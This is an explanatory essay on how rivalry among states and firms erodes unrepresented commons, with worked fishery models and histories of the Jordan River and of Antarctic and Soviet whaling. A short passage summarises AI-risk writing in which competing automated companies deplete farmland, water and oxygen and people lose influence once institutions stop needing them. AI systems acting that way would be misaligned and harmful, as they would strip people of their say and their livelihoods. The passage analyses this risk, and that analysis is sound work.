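# Rivalry among powerful actors and the fate of commons that no one represents

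## What is an unrepresented commons, and what is it said to show?

The Jordan River rises in the mountains on the borders of Lebanon and Syria, runs through Lake Tiberias (the Sea of Galilee) and ends in the Dead Sea after 223 kilometres. Israel, Jordan and Syria all draw on it or its tributaries, and Israel has fought wars with both the others. In the 1950s about 1,300 million cubic metres of water a year reached the Dead Sea. Recent estimates run from 20 to 200 million, according to ESCWA's *Overview of Shared Surface Water*, a survey by the United Nations commission for Western Asia. The Century Foundation, an American think tank, gives 70 to 100 million for the stretch below the lake, and EcoPeace's *Jordan River*, a page by a group campaigning for the river's recovery, gives less than 30 million. Even the highest estimate is only some 15 percent of the old flow. The three states took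 the clean water for their towns and farms, and much of what still runs in the channel is sewage. By EcoPeace's count the valley has lost more than half of its biodiversity. Israel and Jordan signed a peace treaty in 1994 that included a commitment to restore the river, but sixteen years later neither had returned any fresh water to it, and Jordan and Syria had together built a new dam on its largest tributary.

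The Jordan is a commons, a resource that many can use or affect and that is hard to fence off, like a fishery or the atmosphere. Its water is also a common-pool resource, which Ostrom (2000), in *Private and Common Property Rights*, defines as one where it is costly to keep users out and where what one user takes is no longer there for the others. The dead fish below a diversion canal are an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who decides. Rivalry means that actors measure their position against one another, so a state or firm loses something when its competitor gains and it does not. Economists also call a good "rival" when one person's use of it leaves less for the next, whether or not its users are enemies.

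The Jordan had determined advocates in three governments as a source of irrigation water, but for decades it had none as a living river, because no government that decided how the water was used counted the river's own condition among its interests or was required to. The river's condition was therefore an unrepresented interest, and a commons is unrepresented to the extent that such interests depend on it.

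### Hardin's parable and its correction

The best-known account of how many users ruin one resource is Hardin's (1968) *Tragedy of the Commons*, which describes a pasture open to all, an example taken from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds of its sale, which Hardin scores as nearly +1. The extra grazing does harm that he scores as −1, shared among all the herdsmen. With ten equal herdsmen, the one who adds the animal bears −0.1 and comes out 0.9 ahead, while the group breaks even. If the grass thins and the next animal does harm worth −3, the group loses 2 but the herdsman still gains 0.7. Every herdsman has the same incentive, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture fails.

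Hardin was a biologist writing mainly about population growth, which he wanted governments to limit by coercion. Few of the people who repeat his parable also make that argument. But the essay is more relevant to great-power rivalry than its reputation suggests. It opens with the nuclear arms race, in which, as two defence scientists had put it, each side faced "steadily increasing military power and steadily decreasing national security". Hardin treats overpopulation as another problem of that type, one that no new technique can solve. He also blames maritime nations, which hold to the freedom of the seas, for bringing species after species of fish and whale closer to extinction. He describes pollution as the same calculation in reverse, in which a factory owner puts waste into the commons instead of taking something out, because his share of the damage costs him less than cleaning the waste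 would.

The arithmetic holds up, but the word "commons" is misleading. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop (1975), in *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy*, pointed out that common property, in English, German and Roman law alike, belongs to a definite group whose members may use it and exclude everyone else. The villages that held such land set the dates of the grazing season and let a household graze only the stock it could feed through the winter. Where that was too lax, they set quotas, such as one horse, two cows, ten hogs and six geese, a practice the English called stinting. Many of these pastures lasted for centuries, and overgrazing was not the reason lords enclosed them.

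Hardin described open access, in which anyone may use a resource and no rule limits how much they take. He later accepted much of this. Hardin (1998), in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, wrote that his weightiest mistake was omitting the adjective "unmanaged", and that he and Lloyd had analysed only commons where people feel free to help themselves. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years*, go further and reserve the word "commons" for the arrangement by which a community shares a resource, not the resource itself. People ordinarily call the high seas and the air commons whether or not anyone governs them, but their point holds under either usage, because we cannot infer the rules for using a resource from the fact that it is hard to fence.

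Shared use does not doom a resource, and Ostrom, a political scientist, won a Nobel Prize largely for studying users who managed one well. But the high seas and the atmosphere are, as Ostrom says, classic cases of open access, and states are rivals there with no government above them. A government can also create open access on purpose. In the 1950s fishing unions on the American coasts tried to limit entry and catches, and the Department of Justice prosecuted them under antitrust law, which in effect made competition on those fishing grounds compulsory.

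### Voice, dependence and a spokesman

There seem to be three main ways an interest can be protected when powerful actors are competing with one another. It may have a voice, meaning a vote, a lawsuit, a protest or a seat at the negotiation. It may be protected by dependence, because the powerful need it. Or it may have a spokesman, a person or body that presses for it because it cannot press for itself. The distinction between voice and dependence follows *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the future of AI. The paper separates the explicit means by which people steer institutions, such as voting and consumer choice, from the implicit protection people enjoy because economies and states run on their labour.

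Citizens of a democracy usually have both a voice and a state that depends on them. They vote, and the state needs their taxes, work and, in a war, military service. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, argue that in many cases the need came first, and states extended schooling and political rights because they wanted skilled workers and willing armies. Subjects of an autocracy may have very little voice, but a ruler who needs their acquiescence still cannot treat them just as he likes.

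Dependence can also weaken. English peasants had customary rights in the common and the open fields, and the lord's estate depended largely on their farming of the land. Then sheep for the wool trade began to pay better. The lords took over the management of much of the land and displaced the peasants, often without compensation. Those who stayed as labourers still had some value to the estate but had lost secure tenure. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop call this "the true 'tragedy of the commons'".

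People tend to have no voice in decisions made across a border. India diverts most of the Sutlej River, and Pakistani citizens settled on the dry bed on their side. When India decided to release extra water in 2011, the flood wrecked their property and drove out the communities beside the river.

EcoPeace speaks for the lower Jordan, but it has no power beyond publishing and persuading. In 2010, when the group was working as Friends of the Earth Middle East, its report *Towards a Living Jordan River* estimated that the river needed 400 to 600 million cubic metres of water a year to recover. The report called for 220 million from Israel, 100 million from Syria and 90 million from Jordan. EcoPeace, an interested party, says governments and municipalities have since taken first steps. The rivalry also hampered the group's work, because much of the valley is a closed military zone and most people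 have never seen how little water is left.

Dependence is the most complicated of the three. Hardin's herdsmen all depend on the pasture and still ruin it, and whalers depleted the whales they needed. Dependence protects a thing when the actor who needs it would bear the loss and can prevent it by holding back. If ten rivals need the same stock, each knows that the others may take whatever it spares, so its need becomes a reason to take more now. A commons may therefore be useful to every powerful actor and still have no effective protection, unless the users can hold one another to limits.

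### The argument in five steps

Some writers on the future of AI, and some on the environment, reason from cases like these to a general conclusion. Set out in full, the argument is this:

1. Rivalry punishes actors who pay for what their rivals ignore.
2. Checks between rivals protect the rivals, not third parties.
3. Interests without voice, dependence or a spokesman therefore erode.
4. The environment is a long record of this.
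5. People could come to stand where the environment stood, if powerful institutions stopped needing them.

The claim that rivalry puts restrained actors at a disadvantage is theory, which Hardin stated compactly in a later encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*. He supposes that everyone using a commons is an angel except one. The "nonangel" takes more and gains an advantage. Some of the angels see that they are losing out and start to grab their own share before others can. This can happen even if good character is common, since one defector may be enough. The theory requires that restraint carry some disadvantage and that nobody can penalize the defector.

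The claim that checks between rivals leave out third parties is also theoretical, but the Indus basin illustrates it clearly. In September 1960, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru of India and President Ayub Khan of Pakistan signed a treaty that gave India control of three eastern rivers, the Beas, the Ravi and the Sutlej, according to Penn Program in Environmental Humanities' *1947 Partition of India & the River Indus*. Pakistan got most of the use of the three western ones. Lowy Institute's *Parting waters* describes the agreement as dividing rivers rather than sharing water. It worked well as a check between enemies for more than sixty years, until India put it in abeyance in 2025. But it made no provision for environmental flows, the water that a river needs to stay alive, as *Revisiting the 1960 Indus Waters Treaty* notes, and none for managing the pumping of groundwater, according to Shiv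 Nadar University's *Breaking the Flow*. The two governments therefore broke no promise to each other by letting the Ravi dwindle. India diverted its rivers into dams and canals, and the Ravi is now a trickle in Pakistan, according to Classical WMHT (2023), a public radio station.

One treaty is weak evidence about treaties in general. An expert the station interviewed thought nobody could draw up such a division today, because shutting down a river has become "unthinkable". If that is right, rivals' obligations to third parties can change even while the rivalry continues.

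These two claims are not quite enough to support the inference to erosion. An interest can survive without protection if nobody has a competing use for what it needs. Hardin allowed for this, noting that early American frontiersmen could hunt as they pleased because game was plentiful and hunters were few. The inference also requires that the rivals want what the neglected interest depends on, or want to dump their waste in it. It further assumes that conscience and habit count for little under pressure, which is partly a question of fact.

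It is hard to establish from history whether rivalry has long eroded the environment in this way, because damage done during a rivalry may have had other causes. Hardin blamed population growth, and the people of the Jordan valley would have needed a great deal of water under a single government too. But Jewish and Arab nationalists each wanted the larger population, so their contest caused some of the growth. Supporting the argument requires historical evidence that competition made things worse than ordinary demand would have, and the cases examined have to include those in which rivals agreed to protect something.

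The argument ends with a forecast. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch, a researcher on AI risk, tells a story in which competing automated companies exhaust the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines may not. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence more slowly, as AI replaces their work. They also observe that even the worst regimes of the past relied on people, so history holds no example of a society whose institutions had stopped needing them. The argument therefore uses rivers and whales as the closest recorded examples of a party that the powerful could do without. The comparison is far from exact, because people, unlike rivers and whales, begin with votes, shares and the ability to write the rules under which the powerful compete.

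## Why do competitors overuse a resource they all need?

Fisheries economists developed a standard way to compare a resource that rivals share with the same resource under a single owner.

In the summer of 1951 H. Scott Gordon, a young Canadian economist, surveyed Prince Edward Island's fishing industry for the government. Lobster landings had not risen for years, although there were many more fishermen and traps, and the fishermen were poor. Fourteen years before Hardin's essay, Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that the sea yields no rent, meaning no surplus over what the boats and crews could earn elsewhere. Nobody owns the fish, so newcomers keep arriving until the surplus is gone. Gordon's equations described only crudely how fish multiply. Many writers credit him with a better account, but according to Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024),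 in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, who read his correspondence, the biologist Milner Schaefer added it in 1957. Economists call the combination the Gordon–Schaefer model.

### One fishery under different users

A small stock of fish grows slowly because few fish are breeding, and a very large one grows slowly because the fish crowd one another. The model therefore sets yearly growth at 0.4x(1 − x/1,000), where x is the stock, 0.4 is the growth rate of a stock too small for crowding to matter, and 1,000 is the stock the water would hold if nobody fished. The numbers are invented. The catch is 0.001 × effort × stock, so a boat catches less as the fish thin out. A unit of fish sells for 1, and a unit of effort, say one boat working for a week, costs 0.2. If effort stays constant, the stock settles where the catch equals the growth, at 1,000 × (1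 − effort/400).

Under open access, boats keep arriving as long as a unit of effort brings in more than the 0.2 it costs. They stop arriving when the stock has fallen to 200. At that level the stock grows by 64 a year, and the fleet catches all of that growth. This takes 320 units of effort, which cost 64, as much as the catch is worth, so the profit is 0.

A sole owner would keep the stock at 600, the level that gives the highest yearly profit. The catch is then 96, the effort 160, the cost 32 and the profit 64. The owner uses half as many boats as the competitors would and catches 50% more fish.

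Boats keep entering an open fishery after the stock falls to 600, because newcomers look at what the average boat earns. At that stock, a unit of effort brings in 0.6 and costs 0.2, so a newcomer expects a profit of 0.4. But the new boat also leaves fewer fish for the others. The fleet's revenue rises by only 0.2, just enough to cover the new boat's cost, and the remaining 0.4 of the boat's revenue comes out of the other boats' catch. By the time effort reaches 320, the last unit lands 0.2 for its owner and reduces what the others land by 0.8.

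Now suppose that N states share the fishery and nobody else can enter. Each state bears some of the damage its own boats do, and the fewer states there are, the more it bears. If each chooses the effort that earns it the most given what the others are doing, their total effort is N/(N+1) of the open-access level. Two states leave a stock of about 467, and four leave 360.

Two states could instead agree to act as one owner, each sending 80 units of effort and earning 32. If one then raises its effort to 120, the stock falls to 500, and the cheat earns 36 while the other state earns 24. The other state's best reply is to send 100. The cheat's best reply to that is to cut back to 110, and the adjustments continue until each sends about 107 and earns 28.4. Both are then worse off than under the agreement, even though each chose its best reply at every step.

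The two rivals also land slightly more fish than the sole owner, 99.6 against 96, because their stock is closer to 500, the level that sustains the largest possible catch of 100. A government that judged its fishery by tonnage would therefore not notice the overuse.

### Adding someone who does not fish

Suppose someone on shore gains 0.1 a year from every unit of fish left alive. The fish may feed the seabirds that bring visitors to the coast, or people may simply value the fish being there, which economists call existence value. This outsider owns no boat and has no say, so their interest is unrepresented, in the terms used for the Jordan.

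| Who decides | Effort | Stock | Catch | Fishers' profit | Outsider's gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone (open access) | 320 | 200 | 64.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Four rivals | 256 | 360 | 92.2 | 41.0 | 36.0 | 77.0 |
| Two rivals | 213 | 467 | 99.6 | 56.9 | 46.7 | 103.6 |
| Sole owner | 160 | 600 | 96.0 | 64.0 | 60.0 | 124.0 |
| Someone who counts the outsider too | 110 | 725 | 79.8 | 57.8 | 72.5 | 130.3 |

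The sum is highest at a stock of 725, while the owner does best at 600. Going from 600 to 725 would cost the owner 6.25 a year and bring the outsider 12.5, so an outsider with money could pay the owner 9 a year and both would gain. An outsider who has no money, or whom the owner has no reason to talk to, cannot make that bargain. If the living fish were worth 0.32 or more per unit to the outsider, the best stock would be the full 1,000, with no fishing.

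Rivals harm one another, and they also ignore the harm they do to outsiders. An agreement among them fixes the first problem, because each of them can gain by it, but not the second, because no one who signs it loses anything when an outsider does. So even rivals who cooperate perfectly will behave no better than a sole owner would.

In this fishery, the harm the rivals do to each other is the larger problem even for the outsider, who gains 40 when a sole owner replaces open access and only another 12.5 from the last step. Anyone who cares about the seabirds should therefore want the fleets to reach an agreement. But that is because the outsider and the fishers both happen to want a bigger stock. The same agreement would harm a village downstream of the cannery that suffers from the waste of every fish processed, because ending open access raises the catch from 64 to 96 and so increases the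 waste by half.

### The fish war

The states in this example choose a level of effort and keep to it. In *The Great Fish War*, Levhari and Mirman (1980) instead studied two parties that decide each year how much to take, knowing that what they leave is next year's stock. They had international disputes over fishing rights in mind.

*Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) works through the model in detail. The model measures the stock as a share of what the water would hold if nobody fished. The next year's stock is the share left after fishing, raised to the power a, a number between 0 and 1 that describes how the fish recover. If a is 0.5, a remaining stock of 0.25 becomes 0.5. The weight that each country gives to next year's satisfaction compared with this year's is b, also between 0 and 1. Satisfaction is the logarithm of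 a country's own catch, so each extra fish matters a little less than the one before.

A single owner would leave a fraction ab of the stock in the water each year, while two rivals leave only ab/(2 − ab). If a is 0.5 and b is 0.9, the single owner leaves 45 percent and the rivals leave 29 percent. The stock then settles at 0.45 of its unfished size under the single owner and 0.29 under the rivals. The rivals take a larger share of the fish each year but end up catching fewer, about 0.103 of the unfished stock each, compared with 0.124 each if they split the single owner's catch.

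The extra term comes from what each country expects the other to do. Suppose each takes a fraction c of the stock every year. A country that spares a fish knows that its rival will take c of whatever the fish grows into, so its reward for sparing the fish is multiplied by 1 − c. Together the two countries therefore leave a fraction ab(1 − c) of the stock, where a single owner would leave ab. This fraction must equal 1 − 2c, so c = (1 − ab)/(2 − ab) and the fraction left is ab/(2 − ab). The countries leave less than a single owner would, even though both are well informed and value the future as much as it does.

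Rivalry can determine whether a stock survives. Amir and Nannerup also consider fish that multiply by a fixed factor each year, with no crowding. If the fish left after each harvest increase by 15 percent a year and b is again 0.9, the stock grows by 3.5 percent a year under a single owner and shrinks by about 6 percent a year under two rivals. The stock survives in both cases if growth is fast enough and dies out in both if it is slow enough. The exact fractions depend on the formulas used for growth and satisfaction.

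### An owner who destroys his own stock

Ownership does not always protect a fish stock, as the Canadian mathematician Colin Clark showed in two papers, including Clark (1973), *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*. Fish left in the sea are an investment, so the owner compares them with other investments and discounts future income at the rate he could earn elsewhere. The sole owner who kept 600 fish was perfectly patient, meaning his discount rate was zero. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the best stock for him is about 523 fish, and at 40 percent it is about 370, roughly what four patient rivals would leave.

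However impatient he becomes, this owner will not fish the stock below 200, because at that point a unit of effort costs as much as the fish it catches are worth. But some species swim in dense schools, and a fleet that finds the school can catch the last fish nearly as cheaply as the first. The owner's only reason to leave fish in the sea is then the return from their growth, which is limited by the species' natural rate. Clark's example was the blue whale, whose numbers can grow by at most about 10 percent a year. At that rate, a hundred whales become 110 after a year. An owner who kills all hundred and invests the money at 15 percent has the value of 115 whales a year later. He earns more by killing them all now, and the same is true for any number left, down to the last pair.

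Hunting a species to extinction can be profitable when the discount rate exceeds the species' growth rate and the last animals are still worth catching. Munro and Sumaila (2015) give this as the simple version of the condition in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*. Clark's more rigorous condition is a discount rate above twice the growth rate, which would be 20 percent for the blue whale. The higher threshold allows for hunting costs that rise somewhat as the animals become scarce but stay below the price.

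The owner here has no rival to reach an agreement with, and the loss falls on later generations and on anyone who valued the living animals. Munro and Sumaila expect a private owner to give existence value very little weight. They point out that a government manager who did count it would have a reason to stop even where the animals stay cheap to catch.

Economists disagree about how often real fisheries come close to this. *Economics of overexploitation revisited* (Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn, 2007) estimated the most profitable stock in four fisheries, including one for orange roughy, a long-lived, slow-growing fish. In every case it was larger than the stock that gives the biggest sustained catch. According to Solar Daily, that held at discount rates as high as 25 percent for tuna and prawns and 10 percent for orange roughy. *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources* (Clark, Munro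 and Sumaila, 2010) answered that the old fears were "not baseless". Kompas, Hilborn and Grafton replied, in a comment of the same title, that extinction under an owner "cannot be presumed", even where the fish grow slowly and the discount rate is far higher.

Much of the dispute was about the catch formula. In its general version, the catch depends on effort raised to one power and stock raised to another. Both powers are 1 in the fishery above. Clark calculated that if the two powers add up to more than 1, an owner never gains by driving the stock extinct, whatever his discount rate. If they add up to 1 or less, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes extinction profitable. Munro and Sumaila, Clark's allies, note that the other side's own estimates of the powers for one fishery added up to exactly 1. The two positions seem compatible, since extinction by an owner is possible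 but requires special conditions.

Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser find in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* that when the benefit is not proportional to the catch, a discount rate above the growth rate makes extinction optimal for an owner only if the stock is already small. A new owner would therefore preserve a healthy stock, but might wipe out one that rivals had already depleted under open access.

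### When rivals hold back

Rising costs set a floor under the stock even when nobody cooperates. In the example the floor is 200, and it moves with prices and technology. If a state paid half its fleet's costs, boats would keep fishing until the stock fell to 100. A higher fish price also lowers the floor, and scarcity tends to raise the price.

A small number of users also helps, as the table shows, provided that no one else can join. Theory does not quite guarantee that open competition is worse than cooperation. Hartwick (1980), *Intertemporal Common Property Equilibria*, modeled fisheries that boats could enter and leave. He found several possible equilibria for both competitive and cooperative fisheries, so he could not conclude that competition always means too many boats and too few fish.

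The benefit of small numbers depends on what the users want. The figures so far assume that each state cares only about its own profit, but rivals who measure themselves against one another also dislike the other's profit. If two states each count a unit earned by the other as half a unit lost, their combined effort is 256, the same as that of four ordinary competitors. If each counts it as a full unit lost, effort reaches 320, the stock falls to 200, and neither makes a profit. Two such states also have little to negotiate about, because an even-handed agreement would leave the gap between their profits unchanged.

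Less hostile rivals can punish a cheat if they deal with each other repeatedly. In Cave's *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (1987), the two countries in the fish war remember what each has done. They settle on a restrained catch, and if either breaks the arrangement, both go back to the rivals' catch for good. Depending on a and b, this threat can hold them to the catch a single owner would take, or only to one between that and the rivals' catch.

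The effect of the same threat can be calculated for the simpler fishery, assuming that a cheat enjoys the extra profit for ten years before the other states respond and leaving out the time the stock needs to adjust. With two states, the cheat gains 4 a year for a decade and loses about 3.6 a year from then on, so cheating is unprofitable if the state discounts the future at less than about 6.5 percent a year. With ten states, the cheat gains 13 a year and later loses 4.3, and the discount rate must be below about 3 percent for cheating to be unprofitable. Cooperation therefore depends on the number of states, their patience and how quickly they detect cheating. A state that expects a war or a change of regime may not be patient enough to cooperate.

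Amir and Nannerup found that if each country had to announce all its future catches at the start and could never revise them, the two would leave as much fish as a single owner would, even without agreeing on the amount. Each country leaves more because the other cannot respond by catching more. Amir and Nannerup suggest that a regulator could collect such plans and hold users to them. The result fails if one user's sales lower the price the other gets, and it weakens if the stock varies unpredictably, as fish stocks do. The remedy also needs a regulator, which two hostile states do not have.

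Property rights are the most direct way to remove the harm that rivals do to each other. Parent and colleagues trace the tradable quotas that some governments now give to individual fishermen back to Gordon's argument. University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007) reports that Grafton and his co-authors favour individual or community harvesting rights, so that fishers who let a stock rebuild can be sure of benefiting. Some groups of users have also made and enforced such rules themselves. On the high seas, however, no government can grant these rights.

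Even an owner with a secure title faces a difficult start if the stock is already low. Munro and Sumaila explain that in the basic model, the most profitable course is to close the fishery completely until the stock reaches its target. Growth from 200 to 600 would take about four and a half years. The owner loses no profit by waiting, since the open fishery was earning none, but the crews, whose wages were part of its costs, would have to find other work.

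## How did competing fleets deplete whales and fish?

For most of the twentieth century, a handful of fleets hunted whales in Antarctic seas that no government controlled. These seas were the centre of the whaling industry. *Emptying the oceans* (Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2014) estimates that the industry killed nearly 2.9 million large whales worldwide between 1900 and 1999.

Modern whaling began in Norway in the 1860s, when Svend Foyn equipped a motorised catcher boat with a cannon that fired explosive harpoons. Whalers could now hunt blue and fin whales, which had been too fast for them. Sidney Holt's *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere* describes how the companies moved from one coast to the next as they depleted each local population. In 1904 they reached South Georgia, a British island on the edge of the Antarctic.

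Britain held the best harbours in the Antarctic and could therefore decide who hunted there. It limited the licences and the number of catcher boats at each station, and it forbade whalers to kill calves and their mothers. It set no limit on the catch, so it did not quite match the sole owner in the fishery model, but it could keep newcomers out. To escape British control, Norwegian companies built factory ships in the mid-1920s with a slipway in the stern, so that crews could haul whales aboard and process them in the open ocean, far from any harbour. This invention opened access to the whales. In the 1927/28 season, 17 floating factories took 14,000 whales from the Antarctic. Three seasons later, 41 of them took more than 40,000.

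That catch flooded the market for whale oil, which went into soap and margarine, and the price collapsed. In 1932 the British and Norwegian companies agreed on a total catch and gave each expedition a share that it could sell, so that owners of old ships could leave whaling with some money. Catches fell by about a third from the peak. The companies mainly wanted a better price, according to Holt, and the arrangement depended on two nations controlling nearly the whole industry. It lasted two seasons before Unilever, the largest buyer and itself a whaling company, stopped cooperating. Germany, which wanted its own supply of fat, and Japan then sent fleets, and in 1937/38 the industry killed 46,000 whales.

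### One quota and a race for it

Fifteen nations signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in 1946, and the commission it created first met in 1949. The commission took over an Antarctic limit of 16,000 "blue whale units" a season. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, each yielding roughly the same amount of oil. Scientists from Britain, Norway and the United States had picked the number in 1944 without knowing how many whales there were. The Norwegian delegate later conceded that it was "just a bit too much".

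The convention prohibited the commission from dividing the catch limit among nations, because its drafters wanted to keep the established whaling countries from monopolising the whales. Every expedition therefore competed for whales under the same limit. Each reported its catch weekly to a bureau in Norway, which worked out when the fleets would reach the limit and closed the season for everyone on that day.

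Suppose twenty equal expeditions share a catch of 16,000 units, 800 each, and each one's share depends on how many catcher boats it has. If one expedition adds a quarter more boats, it takes about 988 units and the others drop to 790. If all twenty do the same, each is back at 800, with a quarter more boats to pay for and a shorter season. The real fleets did much the same between 1949/50 and 1951/52, when they increased their catchers by a quarter, from 216 to 270, while the catch went from 16,059 units to 16,006. Members of the commission called this competition "the Whaling Olympics".

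Under a fixed total catch, a race between fleets wastes money without killing extra whales. It hurt the whales indirectly, because companies that had paid for bigger fleets needed big catches and their governments resisted cuts. In 1954 the commission's scientists thought that 11,000 or 12,000 units might be sustainable. They recommended 14,500, the biggest cut they thought the members might accept, and the members rejected that too. E. J. Slijper, a Dutch scientist, found the evidence of decline inadequate year after year, and other delegations could treat his doubts as a reason to wait. The convention also let any government exempt itself from a decision by filing an objection within a set period. In 1958 all five Antarctic whaling nations objected to a limit of 14,500, and it went back up to 15,000.

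The companies found it easier to agree on fewer boats than on a lower catch limit, because fewer boats saved each company money while a lower limit would have immediately reduced its income. From 1955/56 all except the Soviet fleet restricted the number of catchers per factory ship, and the total number of catchers dropped from 257 to 225 in a single year. The Bureau of International Whaling Statistics' *International Whaling Statistics XLIV* shows that even with fewer boats, the fleets needed only 69 days to take their whales in each of three seasons in the late 1950s, although the rules allowed them about 90.

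The blue whale unit also contributed to the depletion. In the model fishery, rising costs keep the stock from falling below a certain level, but they did not protect a rare species here, because an Antarctic fleet could pay for its trip with fin whales. Killing a blue whale it met along the way cost little more than a harpoon, and the whale counted for as much as two fins. Whalers could therefore keep killing blue whales long after hunting them alone would have lost money. Around 1930 blue whales supplied more than 80 percent of Antarctic oil, but by 1937/38 over 40 percent of the whales killed were fins. In the 1950s whalers killed more than a quarter of a million fin whales in the Southern Ocean. They turned next to sei whales, and in the 1970s to minkes, the smallest of the group. From the mid-1950s scientists asked for a separate limit for each species, but the commission did not set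 such limits for the Antarctic until 1972, "when there were hardly any 'BWUs' left in the ocean", as Holt later put it.

### National shares and the moratorium

In 1958 Britain suggested that the five nations divide the catch among themselves outside the commission. Norway and the Netherlands left the convention for a time while they haggled. In 1962 the five agreed on 33 percent for Japan, 32 for Norway, 20 for the Soviet Union, 9 for Britain and 6 for the Netherlands. The Dutch, who had at one point held up the agreement over ten units, received 900 and caught 457 the next season.

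Fixed shares should have ended the race, because nobody gained by hurrying. Japan bought British, Norwegian and Dutch fleets mainly to get their quotas. But the shares did not lower the total catch limit, which was still far too high. The limit came down only after three independent scientists, including Holt, made the first formal estimates of the Antarctic stocks. It fell to 9,000 units in 1963/64 and 4,500 two years later.

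Holt came to think that the negotiators had been arranging an orderly end for the industry, which was "mining" whales. He cites Colin Clark's argument that an owner may profit by using up an animal that breeds slowly. The slow cuts and the sale of quotas fit that view, but they would also be expected from people who had sunk money into ships and hoped the pessimists were wrong. Many of those present did believe they were saving the industry. Either way, an agreement among the users did not save the whales, because the whales' survival was worth less to the companies than the next few seasons' oil.

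Whale oil fell from £85 a ton in the mid-1960s to £49 in 1968, which helped drive Norway out of the Antarctic before the politics of whaling changed. Countries that gave up whaling kept their votes in the commission, and others that had never hunted whales joined to have a say, so whales gained representatives with votes. On 23 July 1982 the members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to suspend all commercial whaling from 1986, over the objections of the eight nations that still had whaling industries, according to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*.

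Japan, with Soviet support, had warned that a ban would break up the commission and bring back unregulated whaling, according to *Whaling authority pushes a touchy ban on hunting* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1982). That did not happen. Norway still hunts minke whales under its objection, and Japan hunted under a clause for scientific research until it left the commission in 2019, but neither country's catch has approached the old scale. Still, the vote is weaker evidence for the power of spokesmen than it seems, because little of the industry was left to defend by 1982. The Soviet Union had scrapped or converted four of its last five fleets between 1975 and 1979.

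### The Soviet fleets

The commission worked from badly wrong figures. In November 1993 Alexei Yablokov, science adviser to the Russian president, told a conference in Texas that the Soviet Union had run a huge illegal hunt since 1948. The editors' foreword to *The Truth About Soviet Whaling* (2008), a memoir by the Soviet whale biologist Berzin, describes the speech.

Ivashchenko and Clapham's *Too Much Is Never Enough* reconstructs the hunt from the commission's reports, Soviet publications, declassified industry documents in Russian archives, and interviews with former whalers and scientists. Some of the documents contradict one another. For 1967, the production report of the fleet *Dalniy Vostok* lists 4,785 whales but no right whales, which the convention protected. The scientists and inspectors on board counted 5,097 whales, including 132 right whales and 124 gray whales. Both sets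 of papers were secret, so somebody was hiding the catch even from other Soviet officials. *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific*, by Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, uses the scientists' and inspectors' numbers because people who had served with the fleets said these were the true ones. Where no records survive, it estimates the sperm whale catch from other years. The totals for the North Pacific are therefore less certain than those for the Antarctic.

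| Antarctic, 1946–86 | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Blue, including pygmy blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 |
| Minke | 17,079 | 49,905 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All species, including others | 185,778 | 338,336 |

Soviet crews reported more fin whales than they killed, perhaps to account for oil from protected species. The Soviet Union killed about 534,000 whales worldwide and concealed about 180,000 of them. Two of its fleets took about 25,000 humpbacks south of Australia and New Zealand in two seasons, from 1959 to 1961, and the whaling stations on those coasts closed for lack of whales.

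Ivashchenko and Clapham find the cause in the Soviet planning system. The State Planning Committee set each fleet a production target without regard to the number of whales. Crews that met the target earned a bonus of 25 to 60 percent of their pay, and the next year's target often rose to match their latest output. In 1966, 73 percent of the *Dalniy Vostok*'s catch broke the whaling rules, yet the fleet still missed its target. Two years later its inspectors received a telegram calling the killing of undersized whales unacceptable, together with another proposing that the fleet add 12,000 tons to its plan. The fleet went on killing undersized whales and nursing mothers.

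Yuri Mikhalev, a young biologist on one of the ships, complained until the fisheries minister, Alexander Ishkov, summoned him to Moscow. Clapham and Ivashchenko report his account of the meeting in *A Whale of a Deception*. Ishkov offered to stop the hunt at once if Mikhalev could say what would replace the whale products in the Five-Year Plan. Mikhalev said there would be no whales left for their grandchildren. "Your grandchildren aren't the ones who can remove me from my job!" Ishkov replied.

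The market supplied only some of the reward for Soviet whaling. The fleets belonged to the state and did not have to make a profit. Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century* contrasts the hunt with ordinary environmental crimes, which are usually profitable. Two historians of whaling calculated that the Soviet Union spent 2.4 times as much making whale oil as it would have spent buying it. But they did not know that the catch figures were false, and Ivashchenko and Clapham think the big fleets may have been profitable, as far as the word applies, until the end of the 1960s. The state also sold its sperm oil in Europe for tens of millions of dollars. Still, the decision to kill one more whale came from the state plan, even where no competitor was after the same animal. In 1967 Moscow pressed the *Dalniy Vostok* for more baleen whales to mark fifty years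 since the October Revolution, and the fleet killed 126 right whales in the Sea of Okhotsk, where the convention allowed nobody to hunt them.

Soviet whaling had plenty of rivalry even without a market. Fleets and even individual crews competed officially for honours. Alexei Solyanik, the most successful captain, sent other Soviet fleets to grounds that his own catchers had already emptied. Officials wanted the largest factory ships in the world and had them built. Crew members who asked about illegal catches were usually told that some capitalist fleet would kill the whale anyway. The herdsman in Hardin's pasture reasons the same way, but because officials gave this answer to awkward questions, it is better evidence of how they justified the hunt than of why they ordered it.

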